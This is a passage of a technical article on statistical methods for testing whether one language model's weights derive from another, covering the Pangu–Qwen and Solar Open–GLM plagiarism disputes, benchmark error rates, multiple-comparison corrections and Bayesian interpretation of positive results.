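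Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training another provider's model. Zhang Yushuo (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, quotes the lab as saying that some basic components used code from other open-source models, with the required copyright notices. The origin of the code is not evidence for either side, because a developer can train new weights with borrowed code or reuse old weights with new code. The analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

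### A stronger test of the same pair

In August 2025, Zhang, who developed MDIR, applied it to the disputed pair, Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. The models have different tokenizers but share 101,486 tokens, about two-thirds of each vocabulary. The best rotation between the two sets of embeddings had a trace of 3,862, and Zhang reported a p-value of 10⁻³²²²³⁷³.

The exponent depends on an unproven assumption about trained models, so it should not be taken literally. The trace is more informative. With 5,120 channels, the bound becomes meaningful at a trace of about 278, and an exact copy would reach 5,120. The disputed pair's trace is 75% of that maximum, compared with 71% and 63% for the documented cases of continued pretraining and upcycling described earlier.

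None of the known weaknesses of MDIR could plausibly produce a trace this large. It would take thousands of chance matches between dominant channels. Even if numerical errors had doubled the trace, the true value would be 1,931, which is still about seven times the break-even point.

Zhang reports similarly small p-values for the attention matrices and for the shared expert, an MLP that runs for every token. The result for the shared expert matters most, because borrowed embeddings alone could explain matching attention matrices but not matching hidden units. However, MDIR's p-values are less accurate for hidden units.

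Pangu and Qwen may also show signs of a disguise. For models that started from the same seed, Zhang describes clear diagonal lines in the plotted matrices, meaning that each channel matches the channel with the same number. For Pangu and Qwen, Zhang describes barely visible dots on a white background, under the heading "comprehensive obfuscation". Scattered dots would mean that Pangu's channels are in a different order from Qwen's. Ordinary training does not reorder channels, so someone would have had to reorder them separately. A published list of the matching channels would let others check this.

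Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. MDIR gives the same result in either direction, so Zhang used the models' release dates, about nine months apart, to infer which model came from the other. In their 2026 revision, Zhang and Goldstein instead list Pangu's origin as unclear.

The weights are strong evidence that the two models share an origin, much stronger than the 0.927 figure that started the dispute. But the evidence comes from a single line of research, and Huawei has denied the claim. Huawei could answer it by releasing checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. If the earliest ones were random and led step by step to the released model, the accusation would fail. Neither news report on the denial mentions such a release.

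### The accusation against Solar Open

South Korea's government funds a competition to build domestic AI models. It chose five teams (Upstage, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research) and was due to eliminate at least one in January 2026. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry requires entrants to start from random weights and keep a complete record of training, so a model that reuses pretrained weights does not qualify.

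Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on December 30, 2025. Two days later, Ko Suk-hyun, head of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko cited the high cosine similarity between the two models' normalization gains, which the press called LayerNorm parameters.

Reports differ on how high the similarity was. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives 96.8% "in certain sections", and KoreaTechDesk gives the same number for the LayerNorm parameters in general. But Sionic AI's own later review, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, says the original argument was based on a similarity of 0.99. Sionic AI's figure is the better one to use for its claim. The 96.8% may describe a different selection of layers. Either number would be unremarkable for two independent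 models.

The models do have similar designs, but a developer can copy a design like this without copying any weights. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), by the Upstage Solar Team, describes an arrangement of experts deliberately kept close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For each token, a layer selects 8 of 128 experts and also runs one shared expert. Unlike GLM-4.5, Solar Open has no layers with a single ordinary MLP.

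### How unrelated gains reach 0.99

Normalization gains usually start at 1 and tend to stay positive. Two lists of positive numbers that vary little around their averages have a high cosine similarity, whatever their patterns. Suppose model A has four channels with gains of 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9. The table compares these gains with two other sets. The last column gives the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average from its values, a step called centering.

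| Gains | Pattern compared with A | Cosine with A | Cosine after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 | unrelated | 0.99 | 0 |
| C: 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 | exactly opposite | 0.98 | −1 |

For A and B, the dot product is 1.21 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 4.00. Both lists have a squared length of 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. Nearly all of this comes from the lists' shared average of 1. After centering, A becomes (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and B becomes (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and their dot product is zero.

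More generally, let *v* be the standard deviation of the gains divided by their average, and let *r* be the correlation after centering. If *v* is the same for both models, then

cosine = (1 + *rv*²) / (1 + *v*²)

If the gains typically vary by 10% of their average, *v*² is 0.01, and the cosine must be between 0.98 and 1 whether the patterns are identical, unrelated or opposite. This holds even if the two lists have different averages, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of each list.

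A permutation test would have exposed the error. There are six ways to order two gains of 1.1 and two of 0.9. Compared with B, one order gives a cosine of 1, four give 0.99 and one gives 0.98, so 0.99 is typical of a random order. In a real model, each gain belongs to a particular channel, so Ko could have shuffled one model's gains, using the same order in every layer, and recomputed the cosine. If the real cosine had been no higher than those of the shuffled copies, it would not have been evidence of derivation.

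### The reanalysis

Sionic AI later repeated the comparison with centering and two control pairs. It used INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect made by further training GLM-4.5-Air, as the positive control and an unrelated Phi model from Microsoft as the negative control.

| Comparison | Relation | Cosine before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.95 on average | about 0.01 |
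| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi control | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Before centering, the unrelated model scored higher than Solar Open, which alone would have been enough to reject the original argument. After centering, only the model that derives from GLM still matched. Solar Open's cosine of 0.95 and near-zero correlation also fit the formula above if the gains varied by about 23% of their average.

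A correlation of 0.01 is well within the range expected by chance. Solar Open has 4,096 channels, and randomly shuffling one set of 4,096 gains would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.016. A correlation of 1.00 is more than 60 standard deviations from zero.

The reanalysis removes the evidence for the accusation, but a low correlation between gains cannot by itself prove that Upstage trained its model from scratch. The gains in INTELLECT-3 kept their pattern through one fairly light kind of further training, but gains might not keep it through trillions of tokens of continued pretraining. Someone could also replace the gains or reorder the channels without changing the model's behaviour.

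The gains make up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters, the same share that Upstage gave. In the usual design, each of the model's 48 layers has two sets of 4,096 gains, and there is one more set at the end, for a total of about 397,000 out of 102.6 billion parameters. Ko's argument concerned only these gains, so it provided no evidence about the other parameters, either for or against copying. KoreaTechDesk nevertheless wrote that only 0.0004% of the parameters matched GLM's and that the rest were unique.

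### Upstage's records

Upstage held a public verification session on January 2, the day after the accusation. DigitalToday reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 at a time watched the livestream. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that high cosine similarity is normal for such gains and compared Ko's argument to finding that two English dictionaries have similar contents. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Upstage had also calculated Pearson correlations and found that the patterns did not match.

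Kim also presented training logs, checkpoints and loss curves. According to KoreaTechDesk, they show that the loss started high and gradually fell while scores on a test of general knowledge rose. This pattern is normal for training from random weights. A model that started from GLM's weights would usually begin with a much lower loss, unless its developer had heavily changed the model first.

Checkpoints are more useful than loss curves because others can test them and they would be much harder to fake. An examiner could first compare an early checkpoint with GLM-4.5-Air, since long training would not yet have obscured any inherited weights. The examiner could then compare that checkpoint with the released model to confirm that one led to the other. The single matching test described earlier would suit this second comparison because the order of the hidden units should persist between the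 two.

Upstage's argument about its tokenizer was weaker. Kim said that Solar Open and GLM share about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000, whereas tokenizers from one family usually overlap by more than 70%. But the percentage depends on which vocabulary one divides by, and the same 80,000 tokens are about 53% of GLM's 150,000. More importantly, a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and keep its other weights. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also overlap by less than 70%, yet Zhang found a strong match between their weights.

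Ko deleted the original report and wrote in a later post that the token embeddings of the two models had virtually the same distribution, but attributed this to nearly identical model structures and training code. Two embedding matrices can have the same distribution even if no token has a similar vector in both, so this is not evidence of shared weights. Ko also claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so. Upstage replied that major developers of open models do not publish their training code, so it could not have reused GLM's.

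A separate question concerned the code Upstage had published for running the model. DigitalToday reports that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, as its licence permits, and corrected the wording of the attribution. As in the Pangu case, the question about code doesn't concern where the weights came from.

Ko apologized on January 3. Asia Business Daily quotes Ko as saying that it had seemed right to alert the public quickly, before further internal checks and cross-verification, because the model was a matter of national interest. The science minister, Baek Kyung-hoon, praised both sides for the debate. KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry would do its own additional verification. According to DigitalToday, Upstage was still presenting models under the programme in June 2026, when it announced results for a preview of Solar Open 2.

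### What control pairs would have changed

Both accusations failed to provide good evidence, but for different reasons. Yoon and colleagues had control pairs, but chose a statistic that does not depend on the order of units or channels, so a permutation test could not provide a baseline. Ko's statistic does depend on the order of the channels, but the shared average concealed that dependence. Neither accuser tested the score against the null hypothesis that the models started from separate random weights.

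Control pairs provide a baseline in both cases only if they resemble the disputed pair. A negative control should be a pair of independent models with a similar size, depth, design and training recipe. Among the twelve models in the Pangu study, the closest comparisons came from the Qwen family, and their high scores should have been a warning. Tests on more closely matched pairs from different developers would have shown whether a score of 0.927 was unusual.

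A positive control has to be as hard to detect as the alleged derivation. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the known relatives in the Pangu study, differs only slightly from its parent. Huawei's technical report claims 13 trillion tokens of training, so Nvidia's model is little help in judging whether layer profiles would survive in this case. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a better control because Qwen made it by upcycling. INTELLECT-3 was a suitable control for Ko's claim that Upstage had fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, but it would not be suitable for a claim that Upstage had disguised the model or retrained it at length.

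MDIR, by contrast, had given the right answers on both kinds of control, as described earlier. A further control for the Pangu dispute would compare Qwen2.5-14B with an independent model that also has 5,120 channels and many of the same tokens. The same code should process every pair, so that any bug making all models look alike would also show up in the controls.

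## How low an error rate has been measured

PERMTEST's false-positive rate is proven for every pair of models that meets the proof's assumptions. For AWM, HuRef, layer profiles, the double matching and MDIR, researchers have to measure the rate by running the test on models they know to be independent and counting the false positives.

A measured error rate is an average over the pairs tested. Suppose a test wrongly links 0.1% of independent pairs from different developers, but 20% of independent pairs trained with the same recipe. If nine in ten benchmark pairs come from different developers and the rest share a recipe, the measured rate will be about 2%. But real disputes mostly involve models that already look alike, so the error rate there could be closer to 20%.

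### Scoring a test at low error rates

Lowering a test's threshold catches more related pairs but also wrongly flags more independent ones. The AUC described earlier is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Much of that area comes from thresholds that flag too many independent pairs to be used for an accusation. If 20 of 1,000 independent pairs score higher than every related pair and the other 980 score lower, the AUC is still 0.98, but any threshold that catches even one related pair also flags those 20.

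Two other measures avoid this problem. Partial AUC uses only the part of the curve with low false-positive rates, usually up to 5%. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of related pairs that a test detects when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of independent pairs as related.

The choice of measure can change which method looks better. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared TRAP and MET, two methods that examine only a model's outputs. TRAP had the higher AUC, 0.712 against 0.654, but at a 1% false positive rate it detected 23% of related models, while MET detected 36%.

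### LeaFBench

The same paper introduced LeaFBench, now the most widely used benchmark for these methods. It covers seven lineages, which begin with models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each lineage includes an instruction-tuned model, and all but TinyLlama's also include the original pretrained model. The benchmark treats these 13 models as possible sources and compares each with all 149 entries, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

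Only 65 of the 149 entries have their own weights. These are the 13 source models, 18 fine-tuned models, 9 models with small trained adapters, 9 quantized models, 9 merged models and 7 distilled models. The distilled models count as related to their base because developers made them by training an existing model on a teacher's outputs. The other 84 entries are the seven instruction-tuned models run with different prompts, sampling settings or retrieved documents, or with altered inputs or outputs. These changes can cause errors in a test of outputs, but they don't change the weights, so a test of weights would only be examining the same seven files repeatedly.

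The table gives the results for methods that need access to the weights. Zhang and Goldstein ran MDIR, and Shao and colleagues ran the other four. The gradient method adds random noise inside each model as it runs and compares statistics of the resulting gradients.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
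| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| Layer profiles | spread of attention weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | embedding matrices | 1.000 | 100% |

The three methods that use only weights did much better than the other two. Shao and colleagues suggest that running different models on the same inputs makes their activations and gradients more alike, whereas the weights of independent models have little in common.

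HuRef and layer profiles had a perfect AUC for every source model except TinyLlama, where they scored 0.937 and 0.877, respectively. *SELF* (2025) reports that the SELF method, HuRef and REEF all failed to recognize dot-v2.7, a merged model with only a small share of TinyLlama's weights, as a derivative of TinyLlama.

*SELF* also reran the benchmark with only the 65 entries that have their own weights. HuRef's detection rate at 1% false positives was then 88.8% instead of 94.3%, while REEF's barely changed, at 62.7%. The two studies may have implemented HuRef differently, but removing the repeated entries would probably lower its score, because many of them are exact copies of a source model, which any weight comparison should recognize.

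MDIR made no mistakes, and Zhang and Goldstein report that any threshold from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same verdicts. A range this wide shows that the related pairs were easy for MDIR to recognize, but it doesn't establish how often MDIR would wrongly link independent models outside the benchmark.

### What zero errors can certify

A test with no errors on a benchmark can still have a substantial error rate. If its true false-positive rate is *q*, the probability of no false positives in *n* separate trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this probability 5%:

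*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

AWM made no errors on its 90 independent pairs, which puts an upper bound of about 3.3% on its error rate. Zhu and colleagues tested 141 independent pairs, and no errors at a strict threshold would give an upper bound of about 2.1%. Certifying an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent pairs with no errors.

The double matching's p-values are spread evenly across these pairs, which is further evidence, but a sample of this size gives almost no information about how often independent models would produce a value below 10⁻¹⁰.

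Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool, modelDNA, on LineageBench, a set of 15 published models that they compared with eight possible parents. They took the true parentage from the developers' documentation rather than from the optional Hugging Face tags, which the tool is meant to check. The tool identified all 13 related pairs and linked none of the 107 unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst possible error, so the tool gives no firm verdict when it estimates the probability of a relation at between 0.5 and 0.9. With no errors in 107 unrelated pairs, the upper bound on the rate of false accusations is still about 2.8%.

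### Pairs that reuse the same models

All these bounds assume that each pair is a separate trial, but many of the pairs share a model. AWM's 90 independent pairs come from 20 models, each of which appears in nine pairs.

An error-free result on 90 pairs is weaker evidence when the pairs share models. Suppose 5% of all models had a quirk that made a test link them to every other model. A random pair would then have a 9.75% chance of a false link. If the 90 pairs had no models in common, the chance of seeing no errors would be about 1 in 10,000. But if the pairs were drawn from only 20 models, there would be a 36% chance that none of those models had the quirk, and the test would then get all 90 pairs right.

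Fine-tuned copies add even less, which is why Thakur and Khoury count only separately trained models.

A cautious tester could count only pairs that share no ancestor with any other counted pair. Seven lineages give only three such pairs. The table compares the error-rate bounds from this strict count with those from counting every pair.

| Benchmark | Independent pairs | Bound from all pairs | Non-overlapping pairs | Bound from these |
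|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 90 | 3.3% | 10 | 26% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 141 | 2.1% | 3 | 63% |
| LeaFBench | about 1,660 | 0.2% | 3 | 63% |

The strict count is too pessimistic, because comparing Llama 2 with Gemma adds evidence even after Llama 2 has been compared with Mistral. The right bound is somewhere between the two columns and depends on how much a false link is due to one model's peculiarities and how much to the particular pairing of models. LeaFBench has more than ten times as many independent pairs as the study by Zhu and colleagues, but only one more separately trained lineage (seven versus six).

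### How the mix of pairs changes the result

The same method can do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. At a 1% false positive rate, REEF detected 63% of related pairs on LeaFBench but only 30% of those that Zeng and colleagues assembled to test AWM. HuRef detected 94% on LeaFBench and 87% on the AWM pairs. Half of the related pairs in the AWM study involve continued pretraining, pruning or upcycling, and each independent pair consists of models of similar size.

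Layer profiles detected 99.2% of related pairs on LeaFBench, where most of the derived models had only light further training and could be detected with a threshold close to 1. Detecting more heavily altered models requires a lower threshold, which independent models from the same series begin to exceed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a threshold of 0.92 did not separate same-series pairs from pairs by different developers, and independent models fell on both sides of it.

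LeaFBench contains few pairs that could reveal this weakness. Only two of its lineages, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, come from the same series, and pairs between them make up about 5% of the independent pairs. Shao and colleagues found that layer profiles made no errors on these pairs, but the pairs all repeat one comparison between two training runs, using different descendants.

The same test can give different results for nearly the same model. In the AWM study, HuRef gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a score typical of independent pairs. In LeaFBench, HuRef ranked the instruction-tuned version of that model above essentially all the independent models. For LeaFBench, Shao and colleagues had adapted HuRef to work with newer attention designs, which may explain the difference. A published error rate therefore applies to a particular implementation as well as to a method.

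### The missing hard negatives

A hard negative is a pair of independent models that a test could easily mistake for related ones. The most informative pair would share the same architecture, tokenizer, training data and recipe, and differ only in random seed. LeaFBench has no such pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir describe their 107 unrelated pairs as hard negatives, but these are just every pairing of a suspect model with a base it did not come from.

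To fill other gaps in LeaFBench, Zhang and Goldstein added 25 models, including pruned and upcycled models, very small and very large ones, and RWKV models. MDIR found all the known relations among them with a threshold fixed in advance. The additions also include Moonlight and Kimi K2, which one developer trained separately. This pair is closer to a hard negative than most pairs in LeaFBench, but the two models differ greatly in size.

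Researchers have trained only small numbers of matched models for individual studies. The OLMo control by Zhu and colleagues consists of one pair. Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with two seeds and two datasets includes two pairs that share data but not a seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* reports that models remain distinguishable after training on the same data in the same order, but its tests covered only a handful of seeds.

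Thakur and Khoury built a benchmark by training eight GPT-2 models on the same collection of children's stories, and used three of them for the final test. These three gave 24 independent pairs. In 21, one model was compared with another of the three or with that other model's descendants, and in the remaining 3, a model was compared with a student distilled from it. Their score separated all 24 from the related pairs. However, the models had only about 30 million parameters, and three separate training runs are too few to establish a low error rate.

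More training runs would help, but certifying even a 1% rate for a single recipe takes 299 non-overlapping pairs, or 598 models. Training that many is feasible for models with a few million parameters but far too expensive for models with billions. Small models are an imperfect substitute, because longer training on more data might make independent models more alike. The nine Pythia models that McCann compared would be a cheap place to start. They form 36 pairs, but at most four can be non-overlapping.

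### Searching through many models

An error rate that is acceptable for one comparison can be far too high for a search. If an investigator compares one suspect model with 1,000 unrelated candidates at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test will wrongly flag about 10 of them as relatives. Comparing every pair among 10,000 models takes about 50 million tests. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, which would make about 4.2 trillion pairs.

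False links also tend to cluster. A suspect that wrongly matches Llama 2 7B will probably also match hundreds of its fine-tuned versions, so a search of 1,000 candidates might produce no false links or very many. A long list of matches is therefore little better evidence than one match. An investigator can avoid much of this repetition by comparing the suspect only with base models, as modelDNA does with its collection of 37.

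To keep the chance of any false link at or below 1% with the Bonferroni correction, the investigator divides 0.01 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The tests don't have to be independent, so the correction remains valid when many pairs share a model.

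| Search | Tests | False links expected at a 1% rate | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspect and 37 base models | 37 | 0.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One suspect and 1,000 candidates | 1,000 | 10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| All pairs of 10,000 models | 50 million | 500,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All pairs on Hugging Face | 4.2 trillion | 42 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The expected numbers assume that all the pairs are independent. PERMTEST would need about 5 billion shuffled copies to reach the threshold for 10,000 models, but the matching tests could reach it easily because they gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for known relatives. SeedPrints gave p-values of 0.0005 and 0.002 for two known descendants of Llama 2, which would not be significant after the correction even in a search of 37 base models.

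The number of tests should include every comparison that could have led to an accusation. Someone who tries ten similarity scores, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and reports only the most striking one has up to a 10% chance of a false link. Searching layers or matrices for the best match has the same effect.

Very small p-values can remain significant after any of these corrections, but they are reliable only if the null model (the assumed behaviour of independent pairs) is right. Suppose MDIR's assumption about random rotations failed badly for 1 in 10,000 independent pairs, perhaps because both models had the same kind of dominant channels. If its formula gave these pairs p-values of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a search of 50 million independent pairs would produce about 5,000 false links, and the Bonferroni correction would not remove any of them. Existing benchmarks would almost certainly miss a fault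 this rare.

The proof behind the single matching test rules out such failures when its assumptions hold. Checking those assumptions for one model is far easier than collecting 30,000 independent pairs.

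## What a positive result proves and how much confidence a claim needs

A positive lineage test shows that two models are not independent. The claim that model B derives from model A is narrower, because several other histories could give the same result:

- A derives from B.
- A and B both derive from a third model.
- The models share one component, such as the embedding matrix, and the rest is independent.
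- Both models started from the same random weights, and neither developer used the other's trained model.

A smaller p-value does not help to choose among these histories, because each can produce an extremely small one. For example, Zhu and colleagues found a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Llemma, which both descend from Llama 2, although neither derives from the other.

### Which model came first

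For B to derive from A, B's developer must have had A's weights before B's training ended. Release dates often make it implausible that A derives from B instead. If A's weights were public nine months before B appeared, A could derive from B only if A's developer had obtained B's weights long before their release. But release dates do not rule out a common ancestor, and a model can exist long before it is released. Miqu, for example, was already an old model when it leaked. A developer who claims priority for an unpublished model needs dated evidence, such as a hash of the weights deposited with a third party.

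A's checkpoints are better evidence. If they lead step by step from random weights to A, A did not start from B or from a third model. A match then means B took weights from A's training run or started from the same random weights. Comparing B with each checkpoint could distinguish these two cases. A model built from the finished A should be closest to the last checkpoints, while one that shares only A's starting weights should be closest to the first.

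Without such records, a tester needs a statistic that changes in a predictable direction during training. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use kurtosis, which measures how many of a layer's weights lie far from their average μ:

kurtosis = average of (*w* − μ)⁴ / (average of (*w* − μ)²)²

Kurtosis equals 3 for a bell curve and is higher when there are more extreme values. In the experiments behind the MoTHer method, the kurtosis of a model's weights rose during broad pretraining and fell during fine-tuning on a narrow task. MoTHer links the models whose weights are closest and uses kurtosis to decide which model in each link is the parent. For 105 fully fine-tuned image-recognition models, it got 94% of the links right, including their direction.

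However, the tester has to say in advance which kind of training took place. If A has higher kurtosis than B, then B could be a fine-tuned version of A, or A could have come from further general pretraining of B. The parties to a dispute may disagree about which of these happened. Horwitz and colleagues had to reverse their rule for the image generator Stable Diffusion, because each new version came from more general training.

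Kurtosis has also done poorly on language models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) applied it to 176 models from 16 families. It identified the right parent in 74.4% of decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. MoTHer found the base model in only 3 of the 16 families.

Li and colleagues instead use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. For each of the two disputed models, they compute the changes in weights from it to the other disputed model and from it to the witness, then take the cosine similarity of the two changes. They take the model with the lower cosine to be the parent. For example, suppose a parent has the weights (0, 0), and training moves one child to (1, 0) and another, the witness, to (0, 1). From the parent, the changes are perpendicular, so the cosine is 0. From the first child, the changes are (−1, 0) to the parent and (−1, 1) to the witness,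 so the cosine is 0.71. With one witness, this rule was right in 95.3% of decisions.

That accuracy applies to families in which most models come directly from one base. The rule actually finds the model that lies between the other two. Suppose B derives from A and the witness derives from B, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and the witness at (1, 1). The cosine is 0 measured from B and 0.71 measured from A, so the rule wrongly names B as A's parent.

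A third model known to descend from A cannot show that A came before B, because A would lie between that model and B even if A derived from B. An ancestor of both A and B is more useful. For example, if Code Llama lies between Llama 2 and Llemma, then Llemma probably derives from Llama 2 through Code Llama. For a model trained from scratch, an early checkpoint might serve the same purpose.

The witness method is less reliable at telling a parent and child from two siblings, averaging 82.4% accuracy over the two kinds of pair. Li and colleagues took the true parentage from public model descriptions and have not validated the method against deliberate tampering.

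A model's predictions can also help show which model derives from which. Fine-tuning on a dataset raises the probability that a model assigns to that data, and models derived from it tend to keep some of the increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes a method that uses this to identify a model's parent. The method was right 74% of the time when it had the original training examples, compared with at most 17% for guessing. That could help an investigator decide where to look, but an error rate of about one in four is too high to support an accusation.

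### What a negative result shows

A negative result means the test found no link. It is stronger evidence of independence when the test has more power to detect the kind of derivation in question. Suppose 100 of 200 suspect pairs are related, and a test has 99% power and a 1% false-positive rate. It will return negative results for 99 independent pairs and 1 related pair, so a negative result lowers the chance that a pair is related from 50% to 1%. With only 50% power and the same false-positive rate, the test will miss 50 related pairs, and the chance after a negative result is still about 34%.

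If the developers of the 100 derived models had shuffled the hidden units after training, the single matching test could not distinguish those models from independent ones, and a negative result would leave a 50% chance that two models are related.

Even for undisguised models, there is limited evidence of the tests' power, meaning their chance of detecting a real relationship. Zhu and colleagues detected all 69 related pairs among their Llama-type models. If those pairs were independent, the calculation used earlier for false positives would show only that the power is above about 96%. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the pairs share a model. For disguised models, Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of behaviour-preserving changes might escape MDIR.

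A negative result does not rule out distillation or, if the test covers only the MLPs, borrowed embeddings. A developer's training checkpoints are therefore better evidence that a model was trained from scratch than a negative test is.

### From a false-positive rate to a probability

The chance that a positive result is correct depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

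odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a positive result if B derives from A, divided by the probability of a positive result if B does not. For now, suppose that every model not derived from A is independent of it. If the test detects every derived model and has a false-positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.01, or 100.

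Suppose an investigator searches 1,001 models for the one parent of a suspect model, using a test that always flags the true parent and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. Before the test, the odds that any given candidate is the parent are 1 to 1,000. A positive result raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Counting gives the same answer, since the test will flag the true parent and about 10 unrelated models. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, a positive result would raise the odds to 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

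In the search with a 1% false-positive rate, a model that tests positive has a 91% chance of being independent. Mistaking the 1% for that chance is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

The odds of derivation before the test come from other evidence. They are low for a model picked out by a search and higher if, say, two models share an unusual design and one developer reports an implausibly small training budget. People will disagree about the exact odds, so a tester should report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own.

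The ratio of 100 also applies only to the verdict "positive at a threshold of 0.01". The exact p-value may support a different conclusion. About 0.9% of independent pairs have a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01. If only 0.1% of derived models fall in that range, because nearly all of them have far lower p-values, a p-value of 0.005 favours independence by 9 to 1.

Even a very small p-value may not establish that B derives from A, because both may derive from a third model. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 1% chance that B derives from A, a 1% chance that both derive from a third model, and a 98% chance that they are independent. An extremely small p-value practically rules out independence but fits the other two explanations equally well. The chance that B derives from A is then only 50%, and an even smaller p-value would not raise it.

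### Mistakes outside the statistics

A p-value does not account for errors such as comparing the wrong file, accidentally loading the same model twice, or mistaking a shared random seed for copying.

Let *f* be the test's false-positive rate, and let *e* be the probability that something else produces a positive when B does not derive from A. If the test detects every derived model and the two kinds of error are independent, then

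likelihood ratio = 1 / (*f* + *e* − *fe*)

If mistakes that the p-value doesn't cover cause a positive at rate *e*, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*e*, however small the p-value is. For example, if they cause a positive once in 1,000 cases, the ratio cannot exceed 1,000. The table shows the effect of this limit when the odds before the test are 1 to 1,000.

| Test's false-positive rate | Positives from other mistakes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that B derives from A |
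|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | none | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 99% |

Once a test's false-positive rate is well below the rate of other mistakes, lowering it further makes a positive result hardly more reliable. The tester's time is then better spent checking the files and the code.

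Even well-documented models can be mislabeled. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* reports strong evidence, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that a widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states. Researchers who relied on that documentation would be wrong about the model's history, however careful their statistics were.

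A second analysis helps only if it can fail independently of the first. Suppose that the 1-in-1,000 error rate consists of 4 in 10,000 for wrong files and 6 in 10,000 for faulty code. If a second team writes its own code but uses the same files, it will catch nearly all the coding errors and none of the file errors. The maximum likelihood ratio then rises from 1,000 to about 2,500. To raise it further, the team must obtain the files separately and check their hashes against the developers' own releases.

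### How DNA evidence handles the same problem

Forensic scientists face the same two sources of error. A random match occurs when two people happen to share a DNA profile, and laboratories often put its probability at one in a billion. A false match can also come from contamination, swapped samples or misread results, and these are much more common.

Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a database, and the odds before the match are 1 to 1,000. With a random-match probability of one in a billion and no laboratory errors, the match raises the odds to a million to one. If the laboratory reports a false match in 1 of every 10,000 comparisons of different people, the match raises the odds to only 10 to 1.

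Laboratory errors have sent innocent people to prison. In 1993, a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape partly because of a DNA match, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's and had mistaken the mixture for one person's profile. Later tests excluded Durham, and he left prison in 1997.

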